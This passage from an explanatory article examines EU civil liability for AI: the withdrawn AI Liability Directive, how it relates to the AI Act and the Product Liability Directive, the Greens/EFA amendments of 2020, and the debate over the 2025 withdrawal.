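# Greens/EFA on civil liability for AI and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

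## What is civil liability for AI, and what would the directive have changed?

Civil liability is the law that determines who pays when one person's conduct or product harms another. In the European Union, most of this law is national. Each of the 27 member states has its own rules on negligence, and the EU has harmonised only parts of the field, most notably liability for defective products. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win compensation in national courts. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's official history of the proposal.

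The Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA, or Verts/ALE in many official records) is a political group of Green and regionalist parties in the European Parliament. Several Pirate members also sat with it until 2024. Some of its members opposed the directive's withdrawal, and one of them, the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, was still calling for a new AI liability act in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

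### What a victim has to prove

Most claims outside contract are based on fault. The injured person must prove that the defendant deliberately or negligently did something wrong, that damage occurred, and that the wrong caused it. If a delivery driver runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist can usually prove all three with witnesses, a police report and the injury itself.

When an AI system comes between a human act and the harm, the claimant has to prove both that somebody's fault led the system to produce a particular output and that the output led to the damage. The first link is harder to prove because a trained model rarely contains a faulty line of code that an expert witness can point to. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) states that a victim may find it excessively difficult or even impossible to prove that a specific input, for which a specific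 company is responsible, produced the output.

A second problem is knowing whom to sue. One company may train a model, another build a product on it, and a third configure and run that product. An outsider can't easily tell which of them made the mistake. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI safety, requires companies to document and log their high-risk systems, so much of the evidence exists. But the likely defendants hold it, and the Commission's premise was that the AI Act gives an injured person no right to see it.

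Lawmakers can help a claimant in this position in several ways. Strict liability goes furthest, since the claimant has to prove only damage and causation, not fault. A reversed burden of proof keeps fault as a requirement but makes the defendant disprove it from the outset. A rebuttable presumption is milder. Once the claimant proves certain facts, the court treats a further fact as proved unless the defendant disproves it.

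The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions, which it called "the least interventionist tool", and argued that fully reversing the burden of proof might hamper innovation. In the 233 responses to its public consultation, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most business respondents thought strict liability disproportionate. In effect, the Commission sided with business on strict liability, at least for the first few years.

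### Articles 3 to 5 of the proposal

The directive would have changed only access to evidence and part of the burden of proof. It would have left the meaning of fault, the kinds of damage that can be compensated and the size of awards to national law, and member states could have kept any rules more favourable to claimants.

Article 3 covered evidence only about high-risk systems, as the AI Act defines them. A person who suspected that such a system had harmed them would first ask the company that supplied or used it for the relevant evidence. If the company refused, the person could go to court, even before suing for damages, and present enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could then order the company to disclose whatever was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. Once a lawsuit was under way, the court could also order that evidence be preserved. It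 could demand evidence from companies outside the lawsuit, but only after the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

If a defendant disobeyed the court's order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the missing evidence was supposed to prove. Ignoring the victim's original letter would not have triggered this presumption.

The difficulty is that victims would need some facts before they could obtain others. Cristina Frattone warned in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), a legal analysis of the proposal, that the plausibility requirement could overwhelm potential claimants and so undermine the whole provision. It is hard to say how serious this problem would have been, since no court ever applied the test.

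Article 4 dealt with causation. A court would presume the link between the defendant's fault and the system's output if three conditions held:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3, and the fault was a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output (or the system's failure to produce one).
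- The claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

So the presumption would have covered only the link between the fault and the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, and normally the fault as well. The Commission's examples show how the second condition would have worked. If an operator ran a system outside its permitted area and the damage occurred there, the fault probably influenced the output. A company's failure to file documents with an authority probably did not, because filing them would not have changed what the system did.

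Further limits depended on the system and the defendant. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or puts its name on it) could rely on only five kinds of breach: poor training data; inadequate transparency; a design that prevented effective human oversight; inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity; and failure to correct or recall a system that broke the rules. A claimant suing a professional user of such a system, called the deployer in the final AI Act, could show that the user had ignored the instructions for use or had given the system input data irrelevant to its purpose.

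For high-risk systems, the presumption also did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link directly. The Commission presented this exception as an incentive for companies to document and disclose. It also meant that a claimant who won a broad disclosure order might lose the presumption and have to prove the link from technical records.

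For systems that are not high-risk, there would have been no right to disclosure under Article 3, and the presumption would have applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. Claimants could have shown this difficulty without explaining how the system worked. Frattone objected on Verfassungsblog that such vague wording would lead national courts to interpret it differently, which defeats the purpose of harmonising. People using AI privately would have had the most protection. They would have faced the presumption only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to. Every defendant could have rebutted the presumption, for instance by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

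Article 5 deferred the question of whether operators of certain AI systems should face strict liability and whether they needed insurance. The Commission would have reviewed the directive and reported on both points five years after the deadline for national implementation, or about seven years after the directive entered into force. Parliament had asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems in 2020. The Commission answered that national legal traditions differ, and that the kinds of AI products that might justify such a regime by endangering the general public were "not yet widely available on the market".

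### How the directive fitted with the AI Act and product liability

The Commission designed the proposal as part of a set of measures that includes the AI Act. The AI Act applies before harm occurs. It sets requirements for AI systems, which authorities enforce with checks and penalties, but victims receive none of the money from those penalties. The Act gives individuals little directly, and Frattone counts a right to an explanation and a right to complain to the market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale.

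Product liability covers harm from defective products and is strict, meaning that a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. The EU has had such rules since 1985, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces them. The new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, a point long disputed, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage.

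The directive also contains its own versions of the tools in Articles 3 and 4. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time, though member states may restrict this defence.

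The price of these advantages is a closed list of damage. Only natural persons can claim, and only for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

Under Recital 24 in the preamble to the revised Product Liability Directive, discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss (losing money without any injury to body or property) cannot by themselves trigger liability. The AI Liability Directive was meant to help with such harms by easing fault claims under national law. It would have applied to any type of damage that national law recognises, and to claims by companies as well as individuals, against the users of AI systems as well as their makers.

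Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new Product Liability Directive into national law, and some will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, with just under four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps without publishing a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

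Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and it was officially published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a software practitioner's guide (Januschewsky, 2026). The guide also reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. That makes at least four of the 27 states, and probably a few more, since the Dutch and Slovak drafts were already before parliament in the summer. The delay matters because directives bind states, so a claimant can't normally rely on an untransposed one against a private company.

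Even where the law is ready, it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, although an old AI system can come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, including by an update or continuous learning. Nicolas (2026) also points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that German courts have yet to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

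### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman who has taken a career break applies for an accounting job. The employer uses a recruitment system, bought from a software company, that scores applications and automatically rejects those below a threshold. The system learned from its training data to give lower scores to applicants with career breaks, so it rejects her. She is well qualified and wants compensation for the salary she has lost.

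Under the AI Act she has relatively little to prove. The Act generally classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so she can ask the employer for an explanation and complain to the authority that the system breaks the rules. The authority may investigate and impose a penalty. Even a strong case would not get her compensation this way, but she might be able to use the explanation as evidence elsewhere. Timing could also be a problem, because a package of amendments known as the AI omnibus delayed a core part of the Act, as Stanciuc reported, and a company cannot breach a duty before it applies.

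Under the Product Liability Directive, the rejected applicant would sue the software company and would have to prove a defect, damage of a listed kind and a causal link between them. She normally could not claim against the employer unless it had built the system for its own use or substantially modified it. The system is a product and she could ask the court for disclosure, but her claim would fail because lost salary is pure economic loss and discrimination alone is not listed damage either. Medically recognised depression caused by the rejection would be a listed injury, but the directive compensates losses that result from the injury, and she lost this salary because of the rejection. She would also have to persuade a court that ranking an application badly is a failure of *safety*, which is doubtful.

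The AI Liability Directive would have helped her most. She would claim under national fault law, so whether lost earnings or unequal treatment count as damage would depend on the country. She would ask the software company for records about its training data. If it refused, she could seek a court order, perhaps by comparing her qualifications with those of people who got interviews. If the records showed poor training data, she would have proved one of the five breaches. If the company defied the order during the lawsuit, the court would presume the breach. Data penalising career breaks is reasonably likely to have lowered her score, so the court could then presume that link too. She might also sue the employer if it had ignored the instructions for use.

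She would still have to prove that the low score was the reason she didn't get the job. If forty people applied for one post, a fair score might have got her only an interview. The presumption in Article 4 did not cover this step, which is probably the weakest point of a claim like hers. Only some national laws compensate people for a lost chance, and the directive would not have changed that.

Suppose the system had not rejected her automatically but had passed its score to a recruiter, who glanced at it and turned her down. Recital 15 of the European Commission's proposal excluded damage that follows from a human assessment when the AI system only supplied information or advice, because the victim can trace such harm to a human decision and so proof is no harder than usual. This seems too optimistic about recruitment, where a recruiter with hundreds of applications may do little more than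 confirm the ranking. On a plain reading of the recital, the directive would not cover her claim, so she could not use Article 3 or 4.

Frattone suggested on Verfassungsblog that courts could have narrowed this gap. She drew on the EU Court of Justice's Schufa ruling, which concerned a German agency's credit scores that lenders rely on heavily when deciding on loans. By analogy, harm would not stem from a "human assessment" if the system's recommendation had substantially shaped that assessment. The argument is reasonable, and it helps that the exclusion appeared in a recital, while the operative text referred simply to damage caused by an AI system's output. But no court will rule on it now that the directive has been withdrawn.

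For now, the applicant can rely on national fault law and equal-treatment law. Equal-treatment law can help considerably if the career breaks point to sex discrimination, because EU rules already shift the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts that suggest it. If the system marked her down for something unrelated to a protected characteristic, for example because it misread the layout of her CV, she would have to prove the fault and both halves of the causal chain herself, with only the access to evidence that her country's procedural law allows.

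## What did Greens/EFA ask for in 2020, and what did it get?

Greens/EFA called for new liability rules several years before the Commission proposed any for AI. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a report on civil law and robotics that pressed the Commission to act. After the vote Max Andersson, a Swedish Green speaking for the group, said that society urgently needed to settle who is liable when robots have accidents, and that the current framework was "not good enough". The group's press release, *EU Commission must create a legal framework* (2017), included his statement but did not set out what the new rules should be. It highlighted the robotics report's support for legal access to the source code of AI programs, a subject that members of the group took up again in 2020.

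In 2020 Parliament drew up a report specifically on AI liability. Parliament could not make law by voting for it, because normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission can decline if it gives its reasons. Parliament made such a request and attached a full draft regulation.

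Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), drafted Parliament's text as rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, negotiated for Greens/EFA as its shadow rapporteur. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate who sat with the group, had the same role in the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which gave an opinion. Shadow rapporteurs sign amendments as individual members, so the demands described here are Lagodinsky's and Kolaja's own.

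### The draft, the amendments and the result

Lagodinsky started from a draft that already favoured victims in important ways. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, the rapporteur, Voss (2020), proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for anyone who deployed a high-risk system. Courts would presume that deployers of all other systems were at fault. Voss compared deployers of high-risk systems to the owners of cars or pets, who control something that can endanger the public unpredictably. The EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020) promoted the plan using self-driving cars and drones as examples. Greens/EFA therefore did not have to win strict liability for high-risk systems.

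Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2020/2014(INL)* contains Lagodinsky's 110 amendments, dated 28 May 2020. Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, runs deleted and inserted words together, so readers have to infer some of his wording. The table compares his main demands with the draft and with the resolution that Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

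| Subject | Voss's draft | Lagodinsky's amendments | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend operators | Left to product liability | Liable as operators | Liable as operators unless product liability already covers them |
| High-risk systems | Strict liability | Strict liability, possibly with an exception for frontend operators | Strict liability |
| What counts as high-risk | Exhaustive list | Criteria, with regular updates | Exhaustive list |
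| Other systems | Presumed fault | Presumed fault | Presumed fault |
| Immaterial harm | Excluded | Conflicting versions | Covered if significant and if it causes a verifiable economic loss |
| Cap for death or injury | €10 million for all victims together | None; national rules apply | €2 million per victim |
| Cap for property damage | €2 million for all victims together | None; national rules apply | €1 million per victim, also for immaterial harm |
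| Insurance for high-risk systems | Compulsory | Compulsory, plus a fund for uninsured harm | Compulsory |
| Source code | No deposit | Mandatory deposit | No deposit |

### Who would be liable, and for which systems

Suppose a courier company uses delivery robots, and a software company continuously updates and supports the system that steers them. The courier company is the frontend operator and the software company is the backend operator. Voss wanted to leave the software company's liability to product liability law, which did not yet clearly cover software. Lagodinsky wanted a pedestrian hit by a robot to be able to sue either company as an operator. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) largely adopted Lagodinsky's position.

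Greens/EFA can't take sole credit for that change, because Evelyne Gebhardt, the shadow rapporteur for the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), also sought liability for backend operators, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)*. She disagreed with Voss more fundamentally than Lagodinsky did. She thought a system's risk category should not matter once the system had hurt someone. Under her proposal, a victim would first sue the frontend operator for fault, and if the court found none, the backend operator would be strictly liable.

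Lagodinsky kept Voss's two categories, but one of his amendments came close to Gebhardt's scheme. It let the frontend operator of a high-risk system "prove his or her fault", which makes sense only if he meant the absence of fault. If so, only backend operators would have been strictly liable in practice, and his version would have treated the courier company more leniently than Voss's. But his other amendments made all operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, so it is hard to know what he intended.

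Voss's list of high-risk systems had five entries: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. It did not include software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. Lagodinsky wanted to replace the list with criteria that the Commission would settle in consultation with supervisory authorities, civil society and others. One of his amendments still provided for a regularly updated list of categories, but it would have been based on the criteria. With criteria, a dangerous new system would not escape strict liability merely because nobody had listed it yet. But operators would be less certain whether they must buy insurance, which they need to know before an accident.

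Parliament kept the exhaustive list and told the Commission to review it at least every six months. It also called for strict liability to apply to any unlisted system that had repeatedly caused serious harm, which the Commission could then list with retroactive effect. This exception meets part of the objection to a closed list, but Article 4 of the attached draft regulation, which sets out strict liability, does not include it. Parltrack's *Activities of Emmanuel MAUREL related to 2020/2014(INL)* records that Maurel, the shadow rapporteur for the Left group (GUE/NGL), also wanted a list that did not claim to be complete.

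### Immaterial harm and source code

Voss excluded immaterial harm, meaning harm other than to a person's body or property. He accepted that AI could seriously damage personal rights, but thought existing laws, such as those on discrimination and consumer protection, dealt with this better.

Lagodinsky's amendments are inconsistent on non-material harm. One extended the regulation to a victim's data, digital environment and certain other rights, but only where the infringement could lead to material damage. Another covered non-material harm in general, including data leaks, and required full compensation. Only the broader amendment also appears under Gebhardt's name, so Lagodinsky may have signed a joint text with the S&D while keeping a fallback of his own. Maurel also wanted to cover intangible harm.

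The adopted wording is closer to the narrow version. Someone who was humiliated by an AI system but lost no money would have received no compensation.

Another amendment in Lagodinsky's and Gebhardt's names would have required a legal deposit of documentation for AI systems, including their source code and the data they used. It also sought to protect volunteers who write free software, which anyone may use and modify. If a company built their code into an AI system, the volunteers would not automatically have taken on duties designed for businesses. Parliament left both points out of the recital that the amendment would have changed.

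### Kolaja's position

Kolaja published his own view, *Who you gonna call?*, in July 2020, while the groups were negotiating compromises. He supported a risk-based approach but thought two categories were too crude, with self-driving cars and drones in one and everything else in the other. He wanted the rules to reflect how serious the harm could be, including its effect on fundamental rights. He also wanted lawmakers to consider reversing the burden of proof in specific cases, because it was becoming harder to trace damage back to a human mistake.

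His main reservation was that liability helps only after somebody has suffered harm. To encourage companies to invest in security earlier, he proposed that they all publish their source code so that independent experts could audit it. He also warned against rules that would endanger free and open-source projects.

Publishing source code would probably have achieved less than Kolaja hoped. A trained model's behaviour depends mostly on parameters learned from data, so someone who read only the code would rarely find out why the model rejected a particular applicant. Lagodinsky's deposit would have been more useful here because it included the data, but making training data "easily accessible" would have raised serious privacy and trade secrecy problems.

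Kolaja may have influenced the adopted resolution's request that a revised Product Liability Directive leave room for free and open-source software. The request closely follows an IMCO amendment listed by Parltrack, which Kolaja may well have written. Two other parts of the resolution also resemble his position: it allows for "several levels of risk" and asks the Commission to consider reversing the burden of proof in clearly defined cases. His influence there is less likely, because the IMCO draft opinion by the liberal rapporteur Svenja Hahn already contained similar language on both.

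### What the caps would have meant for victims

Lagodinsky's clearest failure was over the caps on compensation. Suppose a self-driving car injured one person, causing €3 million in losses. Voss's draft capped compensation at €10 million for all the victims of an incident together, so the victim would have received the full amount. Under the adopted text she would have received €2 million. She could have sought the remaining million from the manufacturer, but she would have had to prove a defect. Under Lagodinsky's amendments the operator would have owed whatever damages were due under national rules.

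If the car injured twenty people, each with losses of €1 million, the total would be €20 million. That is twice the draft's limit, so each victim would have received €500,000. Under the adopted text, each would have received the full €1 million, since nobody's losses exceed €2 million. Lagodinsky's version would again have left the amount to national law.

The negotiations therefore made the rapporteur's text worse for some victims and better for others. If the victims had equal losses, the draft was at least as generous as the adopted text when there were fewer than five of them and no more generous when there were more than five, because €10 million split equally among five people is €2 million each.

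This comparison assumes that the adopted cap applied to each person. Article 5(2), which Parliament carried over from the draft, reduces every award proportionally if the combined compensation exceeds the "maximum total amounts" in Article 5(1), but the new Article 5(1) contains only amounts per person. If a court had treated €2 million as the limit for the whole accident, each of the twenty victims would have received €100,000, a tenth of what they would receive under a per-person cap. However, the preamble describes the ceiling as applying to the harm of a single person, and the reduction clause is most likely a leftover from the draft.

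A reasonable argument for capping strict liability is that operators have to pay even if they did nothing wrong, and insurers can price that risk more easily if they know the most they could lose. Voss's cap for a whole incident gave insurers that figure. The adopted per-person cap was less useful to them because nobody knows in advance how many people an accident will injure.

Lagodinsky's amendments would have kept insurance compulsory without setting an amount of cover. They apparently kept the requirement that cover match the amounts in Articles 5 and 6, but would have deleted the figures in Article 5 and the whole of Article 6. National law could have set the amounts instead, but premiums would then have varied between countries.

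The proposed fund would have helped victims whom insurance did not cover. Gebhardt's name is on that amendment too, although she opposed compulsory insurance for AI systems. Lagodinsky also wanted a public register where anyone could look up an AI system's operator, insurance and fund.

Like Voss, Parliament encouraged member states to create special funds for exceptional events. It added that these funds could cover harm from dangerous systems not yet on the list. It rejected a publicly funded EU compensation scheme. The adopted preamble says that victims need a right to "full compensation", but the caps in Article 5 would have prevented this for anyone with large enough losses.

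### Traces of Lagodinsky's amendments

Lagodinsky was more successful with smaller changes. Voss's draft let victims keep only their additional claims under contract. Lagodinsky added claims under the rules on product liability, consumer protection, discrimination, labour and the environment, and Article 2(3) of the adopted text contains the same list in the same order. A victim of discrimination by an AI system could therefore have used equal-treatment law alongside the new regulation.

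He also asked the Commission to examine whether the EU should act against contract clauses that exclude liability. Parliament adopted the request almost word for word and extended it to contracts between businesses. Neither change appears among Gebhardt's or Maurel's amendments, so these are better evidence of his influence than the rules on backend operators, but they are not proof, because members of other groups may have proposed the same thing. The Brussels news service Agence Europe also reports, in *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence*, that JURI settled the report through compromise amendments.

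Not all his contributions favoured victims. In one amendment, he warned that uncertainty about risks should not make insurance so expensive that it held back research and innovation. The adopted resolution includes this warning in nearly the same words.

### What the Commission left out in 2022

The Commission's 2022 proposal postponed strict liability and compulsory insurance, and it dropped the general presumption that operators were at fault. That omission matters most for ordinary software, which Voss's list did not cover.

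For the rejected job applicant in the earlier example, lost salary might have counted as economic loss from immaterial harm if it was above the threshold, because Parliament's preamble mentions biased recruitment decisions among the severe harms that AI could cause. She would have had to prove that the system caused the loss. The employer would then have had to prove that it was not at fault, for instance by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed every update. Under the Commission's proposal, she would normally have had to prove that the employer was at fault.

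In other respects the Commission's proposal offered claimants more than Parliament's draft regulation. Parliament's draft dealt only with operators, while the directive would also have helped claimants suing a system's developer for negligence. The directive also set no caps, left damages to national law and preserved any national rules that were better for claimants. In 2020 Lagodinsky had asked for national rules on damages, and for the EU regulation to override national strict liability only where the regulation was more favourable to victims. On these points the Commission was closer to him than Parliament had been. His amendments are unlikely to be the reason, since a directive that builds on national fault law would leave damages to national law anyway.

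### The group's work from 2022 to 2024

The Commission proposed the new Product Liability Directive at the same time. Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products* lists Lagodinsky and Kolaja as the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteurs for it. The file moved quickly and met little opposition. Agence Europe's *Product liability, MEPs adopt their position* reported that JURI and IMCO approved their joint negotiating position on 9 October 2023 by 33 votes to 2. The full Parliament later backed the directive by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions.

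The new directive settled some of the questions from 2020. It covers software but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which is close to what both men had wanted. The Commission's proposal was already similar, so the result is weak evidence of the group's influence.

The AI Liability Directive, which people like the rejected applicant needed more, had made much less progress. On 19 September 2024, Parliament's research service published a study recommending a broader scope for the directive. The study also revived the idea of strict liability, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. Less than five months later, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal.

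## Why did Greens/EFA members oppose the withdrawal, and do their arguments hold?

On 11 February 2025 the Commission published its 2025 work programme, which listed the AI Liability Directive among the proposals it planned to withdraw and gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission said it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach (Coulter, *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit*, 2025).

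On the same day, US Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that international rules should "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", as quoted by the technology site eWeek. Some journalists connected the two events.

### Why the Commission gave up

There is fairly good evidence for the official reason. Nannini (2025), in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, used trade press reports to reconstruct the talks among governments. France led the opposition, and by October 2024 was saying that the proposal "does not seem justified". Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations. Governments that were more sympathetic, such as those of the Netherlands and Sweden, still found the text too complicated. The right to disclosure caused the most argument, partly because Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania had nothing comparable in their own law,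 so claimants there probably had the most to gain from it. Parliament was divided too. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reported a lively exchange in IMCO on 28 January, two weeks before Vance spoke.

But nobody had really tested whether an agreement was possible. Parliament had paused its work until the AI Act was finished (Bertolini, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, 2025), and the governments had held only preliminary discussions. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing, according to the European Parliament's official history of the proposal.

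The evidence for American influence is mostly about timing. Datta and Hartmann (2025) reported in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* that the Commission added the directive to the withdrawal list in the final version of the work programme, following the criticism in Paris. Nannini adds that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the directive, was still publicly defending it on the day his colleagues decided to drop it. This suggests that the Commission decided late, but it doesn't show why, and EU officials denied giving in to American pressure. The directive was already in trouble before the summit, so the speech probably affected the timing at most.

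### What van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky said

Kim van Sparrentak objected to the withdrawal at an IMCO meeting on 18 February. According to Kroet, in *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*, she said it showed "a lack of understanding" of why the Commission had proposed the directive. She said the directive was meant to protect people and small and medium-sized companies, "not to bully companies".

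She was partly right about small companies. They could have used the directive to claim against a larger supplier. In the Commission's consultation, smaller businesses were particularly likely to support easing the burden of proof. But a small company that sold or used AI could also have been the defendant.

On 9 April, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, defended the withdrawal before JURI. She argued that the directive would not have produced uniform rules, because each member state implements a directive in its own way. She also wanted to implement the AI Act fully and simplify existing digital rules before proposing new ones. Lagodinsky replied that he was "very puzzled" about the reasons and that the Commission needed to consult Parliament and the Council, as Kroet reported in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*.

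His puzzlement is understandable. In February the problem was that lawmakers would not agree, and by April it was also that the Commission had chosen the wrong type of law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) called a directive "the most suitable instrument" because member states could fit it into their own liability systems. If national variation was the problem, the obvious remedy was a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Virkkunen said she favoured regulations in general, but she did not offer one on AI liability.

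Lagodinsky set out his full case in *Op-ed* (2025), which The Parliament Magazine published on 25 April. He and van Sparrentak spoke as individual members, and the group does not appear to have issued a statement on the withdrawal.

### Would the directive have replaced 27 sets of rules?

Lagodinsky's main complaint is that companies now face 27 legal systems and can't predict how a judge in any of them will treat AI. The Commission made much the same argument in 2022. But the directive would have left most of those differences in place.

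If a German company's AI system causes damage in Portugal, Portuguese law normally applies, because the default rule is the law of the country where the damage occurs. The directive would have given every country similar rules on disclosure and on one causal link, but Portuguese law would still have determined what counts as negligence, which losses the victim can recover, how several defendants share liability and how long the victim has to sue. The German company would still have needed a Portuguese lawyer. Frattone made this point on Verfassungsblog and concluded that the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses.

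The argument is stronger as a prediction that national laws will diverge further. The Commission's proposal cited AI strategies in Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal that mentioned plans to clarify liability. Bertolini points to Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving and to an Italian bill on AI. Once governments have such laws, they will be reluctant to give them up for a common European rule. But the directive would have set only a minimum, so governments could still have added different rules that favoured claimants.

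### Do other EU laws cover the same ground?

Some opponents of the proposed directive said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive made it redundant. Lagodinsky called this "wrong, misinformed or manipulative". He is right about the AI Act, which does not determine who compensates the victim.

The dispute over product liability is more serious. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative who drafted IMCO's opinion, considered the AI Liability Directive "premature and unnecessary". Technology companies' representatives also argued that the Product Liability Directive dealt with the issue, but it doesn't cover discrimination, pure economic loss or damage to a company's equipment.

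Svenja Hahn, the German liberal who had drafted IMCO's opinion in 2020, made a better version of the argument. She said that product liability and national tort law (the law of civil wrongs) together gave consumers enough ways to claim. National law does often recognise the losses that product liability excludes. But the directive addressed whether victims could prove their claims, and there was little evidence that they needed help with this. Czechia noted that nobody had produced court cases showing a need for new legislation. This is a fair criticism, although people who expect to be unable to prove a claim may never bring one.

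Calling the directive "premature" is also easier to defend than calling it "unnecessary". Andreas Schwab, a German EPP member, wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and look at liability again two years later. Lawmakers would then have had more evidence, but people harmed in the meantime would have had to rely on the existing rules.

Lagodinsky also wrote that any law student knows the difference between "product liability" and "producer's liability". The distinction comes from German law. *Produkthaftung*, or product liability, is the strict liability that the EU directive requires. *Produzentenhaftung*, or producer's liability, is part of ordinary negligence law and also protects business property. It is based on a manufacturer's duties to design and make products safely, give proper instructions and watch for dangers after the sale. In a well-known 1968 case, a farmer had lost thousands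 of chickens after a vet gave them a contaminated vaccine, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice required the manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault.

The distinction supports his claim that the two directives served different purposes. But it also shows that German courts already gave people suing a manufacturer more help with proving fault than the AI Liability Directive would have. And "producer's liability" is too narrow a label for the proposal, which also covered companies that use AI, such as the rejected job applicant's employer.

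### Would it have encouraged investment?

Lagodinsky argues that companies invest less when the law is unclear. He says Virkkunen thinks that more liability rules could discourage investment. He gives no figures for either view.

In 2022, the Commission cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, making it the leading one. The Commission also estimated that its preferred approach would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. The survey is ambiguous, because companies worried about liability may want clearer rules or may just not want to be sued, and the directive would have made suing easier. The market estimate is also inconclusive, because it was a forecast based on an economic study the Commission had ordered.

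Nannini offers the fullest defence of Lagodinsky's view. He argues that differences between national liability rules hurt European start-ups most, because large American companies can afford lawyers in every country. This is plausible, but he calls his analysis conceptual and leaves it to future research to measure the effect, for example by comparing start-up formation and venture capital in countries with different rules.

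Some of Nannini's evidence does not fit his argument well. He cites research finding that the General Data Protection Regulation reduced EU companies' profits by 8.1% on average, and treats this as a preview of what fragmented liability rules would cost. But that law is itself an EU regulation, so the figure reflects the cost of complying with a common rule at least as much as the cost of national differences. He also contrasts Europe's weak AI investment with that of the United States, but US tort law differs from state to state. Fragmented liability law evidently does not prevent heavy investment, though it may still discourage some.

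In a more relevant study he cites, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that low to moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, while very high costs could suppress it. This counts against the idea that liability always holds innovation back, but it doesn't show that uniform rules would help.

Industry had no better evidence. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, welcomed the withdrawal and cited concerns among companies, governments and members of Parliament. Those concerns show that the proposal was unpopular, but not that it would have reduced investment. The directive would have changed so little of national law that its effect on investment, whether positive or negative, would probably have been small.

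### Lagodinsky's hard cases

Lagodinsky gave four examples of harm that he thought other EU laws would not cover. They are a better test of the directive than his general arguments, because Articles 3 and 4 would have helped some of the victims in them much more than others.

His first example is damage to professional tools. Suppose an AI-controlled cutting machine catches fire and destroys a printing company's press. The Product Liability Directive does not compensate the printer, so this gap is real. The AI Liability Directive could have helped, but Article 1 in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* limits it to claims outside contract. If the printer had bought the machine from the company it wanted to sue, contract law might have governed the dispute. If the machine's AI was not high-risk, the printer would have had no right to disclosure and would have found it harder to obtain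 the presumption of causation.

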